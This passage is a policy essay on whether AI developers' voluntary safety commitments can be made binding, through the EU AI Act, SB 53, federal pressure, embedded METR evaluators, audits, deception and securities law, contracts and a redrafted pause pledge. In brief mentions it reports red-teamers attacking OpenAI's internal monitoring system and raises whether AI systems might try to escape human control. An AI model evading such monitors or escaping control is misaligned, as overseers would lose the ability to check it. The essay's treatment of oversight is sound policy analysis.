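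Nothing in the AI Act requires a signatory to stay in the EU Code. A company that left would lose the Code's convenient route to compliance and would probably attract the Commission's attention, as Twitter did when it left the disinformation code. The Act would still apply to it, so leaving would be of little use unless the company thought it could comply more cheaply in some other way.

A rollback also has different consequences in Europe. Suppose Alder changes its framework to stop testing whether its models can help make biological weapons, and frankly explains in public that the tests were too slow. California could do little, because Alder would be following its new framework. Under the AI Act, Alder would still have to assess and reduce the systemic risk, and the Commission could find its new framework inadequate. The Code also requires signatories to give the Commission's AI Office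 an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator learns of a change sooner than Californians do, although the general public may not.

European law still leaves companies a lot of discretion. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable. The Commission can dispute those criteria, but it needs enough expertise to argue with the people who built the model.

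Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

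For Alder, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. That is still less than the $2 billion it hoped to earn by releasing a model early. The Commission's power to withdraw the model may be the better deterrent, because it would take away part of that gain. But it affects only European sales, and a model that a company uses internally in California may never reach the European market. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to know how it will use them against a leading developer.

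### Federal pressure without a safety law

The federal government had no comparable statute in 2026, but it had other ways to influence companies. President Trump's June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement.

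On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, not to set AI safety standards, but the episode showed every other developer that the government could take a model off the market within days. A company deciding whether to join the "voluntary" framework would have to consider what might happen if it declined. In terms of the staying condition, the penalty for leaving could be very high even though no text mentions one.

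Pressure of this sort can change a company's conduct faster than SB 53 can, but it is a poor way to make a safety promise binding. In August, the companies and the government agreed on arrangements for reviewing models without publishing the terms, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about them. If Alder hands over a model late, or the government quietly excuses it from a test, outsiders have no published terms to check this against. Officials could also apply the pressure for reasons other than safety, or stop applying it if the current administration or a later one lost interest.

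A federal statute would solve some of these problems, but Congress has not passed one. In September 2026, opponents blocked a federal safety-review bill. Amodei, who had already called for mandatory outside evaluators, set out five principles for legislation in November.

| Route | In force | Who is covered | What the company owes | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Main duties: frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A framework of its own design, which it must follow | $1 million per violation |
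| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Main duties: the same revenue threshold | A framework that it must follow, subject to rules from a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for systemic risk | Adequate assessment and reduction of systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model |
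| US federal testing framework | Agreed August 2026 | Unpublished | Access for the government before release; detailed terms unpublished | None stated |

### Do companies promise less when a promise is enforceable?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Alder can be fined for breaking any specific promise it adds to its framework. If it had planned to promise a month of outside testing, its lawyers might advise it to promise only "appropriate" testing, or to put the one-month commitment in a separate document.

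Anthropic put its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026.

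This supports part of the objection, since both companies kept their most ambitious statements out of the document they wrote for regulators. Two months after making this division, Anthropic also removed its pledge to pause from its voluntary policy. But its staff had been discussing that change since January 2025, before California passed SB 53, and Anthropic did not give fear of being sued as a reason. The timing is therefore poor evidence that the law led Anthropic to remove the pledge.

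The compliance documents count against the objection because they cover some dangers that the companies dropped from their voluntary policies. The compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 covered cyberattacks, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons. Anthropic dropped all three from its voluntary policy when it rewrote that policy in February. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its 2026 legal framework covers harmful manipulation, probably because the EU Code names manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

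A company could list nuclear weapons as a danger and still promise to do very little about them. OpenAI's missing risk tiers suggest that companies may fail to carry out even a modest commitment in a legal document. The comparison cannot settle whether SB 53 and the AI Act led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise less overall in 2026, because nobody can observe what they would have promised without those laws.

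Keeping voluntary commitments in a separate document may also protect a company less than it hopes. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also fit that definition. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance document. If Alder announced a month of outside testing in a voluntary policy without intending to carry it out, it might still break the law.

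The usual reply to the objection is that a legal minimum makes caution cheaper. Suppose a month of outside testing costs Alder $10 million in fees, and Alder loses another $60 million in sales because Birch skips the tests and releases first. Keeping a voluntary promise to test then costs Alder $70 million. If a law makes Birch do the same tests, Alder no longer loses those sales, and the cost falls to $10 million. Alder might then be willing to promise more than before, because most of the cost of its promise came from losing sales to Birch.

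That argument works much better for the EU than for California. SB 53 makes Birch follow its own framework, but Birch can legally undercut Alder by writing one that doesn't require a month of testing. The AI Act requires both companies to assess and reduce systemic risks adequately, so a regulator could stop Birch from doing much less than Alder. How much this protects Alder depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate and how much of the competition takes place in Europe.

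Companies can also treat a legal minimum as a maximum. A developer under pressure from investors may find it easier to defend spending on what the law requires than on anything beyond it. The requirement would then replace the vaguer, more ambitious promises that some companies used to make. The public would lose little if companies would have abandoned those promises as soon as they became expensive, but a low minimum could leave people less protected than before if companies would have kept them.

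## What could make leaving costly without a new law?

Even without a new law, companies, customers, investors and outside researchers can make abandoning a commitment more damaging for the company that made it, or more likely to be noticed.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. The evaluator might notice when the company drops a commitment without leaving a public trace, such as by never running a test it promised. Under the commitment Amodei made for Anthropic in September 2026, embedded evaluators also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside some banks.

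The first team comes from METR and started in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the internal design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators also work with its rivals and might leak it by accident.

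METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can make it remove information in categories fixed in advance, and decides what falls into them. In return, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had.

Anthropic can probably end the arrangement at any time. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out, but the terms don't seem to resolve the objection, since Anthropic calls the arrangement voluntary and is not known to have given METR any right to stay. If Anthropic removed the team, METR could tell the public, which would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, but it would be harder to notice if Anthropic gradually told the evaluators less.

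Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

Money is less of a problem for METR, which had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and is discussing paying for part of the embedded work itself. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. It says it would prefer a pooled or government fund, but none exists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

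METR's recent reviews suggest that inside access reveals things that public reports leave out. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor overall. Outsiders know this only because METR read the private version and was free to discuss it.

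The public may see little of the evidence from such work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team.

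When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to share the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

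OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said his company would admit evaluators too. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But a three-week visit can't show whether a company keeps its promises afterward, and OpenAI is not known to have admitted a permanent team.

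### Audits, old versions and insiders

An audit is periodic, so it costs a company less than a permanent team and catches less. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures. The signatories of the White House Accord also promised outside assessment.

An audit can miss a rollback. Suppose Alder weakens a rule in March and the auditor arrives in June. If the auditor compares Alder's conduct with the rules as they stand in June, Alder passes. To catch the change, the auditor would have to start from the previous year's version and publish a list of everything Alder had since removed or softened.

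A more basic objection is that companies don't yet make many claims an auditor could check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. METR (2026) encountered this problem in its original review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

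For now, auditors can check narrow promises more easily than broad ones. They can confirm that Alder gave outsiders access to a model for 30 days, even if nobody can say for certain what 30 days of testing proves.

A company can also leave an audit. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option". This probably made joining easier, but it means readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out.

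Version histories are much cheaper and need no inspector. With them, a rollback will almost certainly come to light if someone compares the texts instead of relying on the company's own list of changes. But even a perfect version history would not show whether anyone inside the company followed the text.

Employees often know when a company has breached its own safety policy. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and to more than one person, and sends the board a quarterly summary. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. OpenAI's departure agreements let it threaten the vested shares of former employees who criticised it, until a public outcry in May 2024 made it drop the practice.

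One weakness of Anthropic's reporting channel is that it ends inside the company. If an investigation confirms a serious breach, Anthropic must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. Reporting a breach also requires a fairly clear rule. If the policy promises "appropriate" testing, an employee who sees a shorter test than usual has little to report.

### Have boards ever blocked a rollback?

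A board that must approve changes can make a rollback slower and more embarrassing for the executives who want it. Anthropic's board has this power, but there is no known case of that board, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, or OpenAI's board blocking a rollback.

That record is weak evidence, since a successful objection would probably stay secret. Anthropic would not publish a policy that its board had rejected, so its eight published revisions are all ones the board accepted. Executives may also have dropped ideas that they expected the board to refuse. But the board did approve removing the pledge to pause, the change that a board intent on keeping the old policy would have been most likely to block.

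Directors may also find their power hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The dispute was not about a rollback, but it could make directors hesitate to block one.

The trust would be a stronger check if it could veto any change that weakened the policy. An easier improvement would be to publish the trust's advice. If the trustees opposed a rollback and the board went ahead anyway, employees and investors would find out, and the company would have to answer an objection from people it chose for their judgement.

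### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already forbids American companies from deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The FTC has often used this rule against companies that broke their privacy policies, which, like AI safety commitments, were voluntary promises.

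The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order, often by settlement, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. So a voluntary promise can become binding, but only after the company has broken it and the FTC has acted.

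Deception law works best against a company that breaks a commitment without saying so. If Alder tells customers that outsiders test every model when they don't, the statement is false. If Alder announces that it will stop the tests next month, it hasn't misled anyone about what it will do then. Alder could also argue that a promise about models it uses only internally does not affect what consumers buy.

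The FTC is not known to have penalised an AI company for dropping a safety promise, and the Trump administration has told it to review investigations that might burden AI innovation. States have similar laws, including the one behind California's suit against OpenAI.

### Promises that investors rely on

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company have long had public shareholders, and Anthropic plans to sell shares. Their investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement, but they usually have to prove that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. If the statement is in the documents that register a new share sale, buyers generally don't have to prove either.

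This may already have affected what Anthropic discloses, since it declared in its prospectus that it had met its AI-research threshold. New evidence or METR's assessment five days earlier could explain the declaration, but a company also has a strong legal reason to be candid in its prospectus.

Hedged wording defeats many of these claims. Courts treat a statement such as "safety is our highest priority" as puffery, meaning it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. For this reason, a federal appeals court in 2019 dismissed a claim based partly on the health insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance. An honest opinion does not count as a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Companies also have some protection for predictions that come with meaningful warnings, although the statutory protection excludes initial public offerings.

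Suppose Alder writes, "We aim to test frontier models thoroughly, and our approach may evolve." If Alder then tests one model for an afternoon, an investor would struggle to show that the sentence was false. If Alder had written, "Outside experts tested each of our last four models for at least 30 days," one missing test would make the statement false.

Specific safety claims can lead to expensive lawsuits. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors in the coal company Massey Energy alleged that it had misled them about safety, including by publishing accident rates that made its mines look safer than they were. A court let the case go ahead, and the case settled for $265 million.

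Even a precise promise gives investors little basis for a claim if the company meant it at the time and later changed its mind. Investors must also have lost money. If Alder drops a costly safeguard and its share price rises, shareholders have no loss to claim for, even though the public may be in more danger.

Liability for accidents could cover some cases that investors cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. An injured person could point to a safeguard that Alder had called necessary and then dropped. This would be awkward evidence for Alder, though not proof of negligence. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient on its own. It takes effect only after someone has been hurt, and it may lead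 a company's lawyers to advise against ever calling a safeguard necessary.

### Contracts and money

A promise on a website usually gives nobody the right to sue for breach of contract, but a paying customer can get that right by writing the promise into its contract. A bank buying access to Alder's model could insist that Alder keep to the safety framework that was in force when they signed, give 90 days' warning of any weaker version, and refund the bank if it wants to end the contract.

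If enough large customers had such terms, a rollback would put substantial revenue at risk. No leading developer is known to have accepted such terms for its whole safety framework. The bank's threat to leave would also not deter Alder if Alder had the best model and the bank would stay anyway.

A government can also use its purchasing to make it expensive for a company to leave a commitment. But it may instead want the company to leave, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and its purchasing then makes it expensive to stay.

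Insurers have a more consistent interest in preventing accidents, and they gave nuclear operators a powerful reason to stay in the industry's inspection body. An insurer could raise Alder's premium or cancel its cover after a rollback. But it would first have to price the risk, which is difficult when the worst accidents have never happened. In 2025, some insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, which would leave them no AI cover to reprice or cancel if a company abandoned its commitments.

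Lenders could tie a company's interest rate to whether it keeps its safety promises. The Italian utility Enel issued bonds whose rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if it missed certain environmental targets, and it had to pay the increase after missing its 2023 emissions target. On $10 billion of debt, the same increase would cost Alder $25 million a year. That is more than a plausible fine under California's law, but far too little to deter Alder from releasing a model early to earn $2 billion.

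A forfeitable deposit could be big enough to deter Alder from breaking its promise. Alder would give money to an independent trustee and lose it, perhaps to a fund for safety research, if it broke the promise. If a breach were worth $2 billion to Alder and outsiders had a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be at least $4 billion. Better detection would make a smaller deposit sufficient. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance to 80%, the minimum would fall to $2.5 billion.

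No AI developer is known to have made such a deposit. A small company couldn't afford one, and a court might refuse to enforce the loss of the deposit, as it might with any excessive penalty in a contract.

Another possibility is a promise that takes effect only when enough rivals have made it. The Paris Agreement worked this way, coming into force once at least 55 parties that produced at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. With a threshold like that, Alder could pledge to pause without fear of pausing alone. Anthropic's competitor terms are loosely similar, but they depend on evidence that rivals are safe or far behind. Nobody can say in advance exactly when that condition will be met, so it is harder to check than a count of signatures.

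If Alder requires all five of its main rivals to sign before the pledge takes effect, any one of them can block it. If it requires only two, the other three can stay out and get ahead. Signing also requires nothing of a company until the last required signature arrives, so a company that expects the pledge to fail can sign for the publicity.

### Redrafting a pledge to pause

Much of the trouble so far comes from wording that lets the company decide everything. Suppose Alder publishes this pledge: "If a model poses unacceptable risks, we will consider pausing development until appropriate safeguards are in place. This policy may evolve." Alder decides which risks are unacceptable, whether it has to do more than consider a pause, and when to change the policy.

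A stricter version would be a contract between Alder and a non-profit evaluator, which agrees to do the testing in return:

1. *Coverage.* The pledge covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including updates and models built by affiliated companies.
2. *Trigger.* Alder stops training, using and releasing a model within 24 hours if it completes any attack on an agreed list without human help. A test that Alder skips or does not finish counts as a failure.
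3. *Restart.* Work resumes when the evaluator confirms in writing that the agreed safeguards stop those attacks.
4. *Changes.* Alder publishes any weaker rule, with its reasons, 180 days before the rule applies. Models already in training stay under the old rule. Alder and the evaluator can replace a faulty test at once if they both agree that it is faulty.
5. *Disputes.* An independent arbitrator settles disputed wording within 14 days, and Alder stays paused in the meantime.
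6. *Leaving.* The pledge renews every year. Alder can leave with a year's notice and must keep the pledge until its last day.
7. *Breach.* Alder loses a deposit of $2.5 billion, and the evaluator may publish what happened.

The 180 days are a cooling-off period. Suppose a model fails on 1 March and Alder publishes a weaker rule on 2 March. The weaker rule takes effect on 29 August and never applies to the model that failed. Alder can therefore still weaken a rule because of what it has learned, but not to launch a model that has already failed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has such a delay.

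| Form of exit | After the redraft |
|---|---|
| Never joining | Open, and more attractive because the terms are strict |
| Formal withdrawal | Open, after a year in which every duty still applies |
| Rollback | Open, but public, slow and useless for a model already in training |
| Reinterpretation | Mostly closed, because the arbitrator has the last word |
| Silent non-performance | Riskier if the evaluator has inside access, but possible with a hidden model |
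| Letting the promise lapse | Closed, because the pledge renews unless Alder gives notice |

The fourth clause addresses the defenders' worry that a company could get stuck with a useless test. It lets Alder get out of a mistake quickly, but only if the evaluator agrees that it was a mistake. A timid evaluator would agree too easily, and an overcautious one could keep Alder paused for months over a test that showed very little.

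Alder could also break the pledge openly and give up the deposit. The $2.5 billion figure was based on early release being worth $2 billion. If the model might put Alder permanently ahead, early release could be worth many times that, and Alder might not be able to raise a deposit large enough to deter a breach.

Alder's easiest way out is to refuse the contract and publish the vague version instead. Alder might be more willing to sign if the contract took effect only once three rivals had signed the same terms. But the four companies would then probably want a government's permission under competition law before any of them signed.
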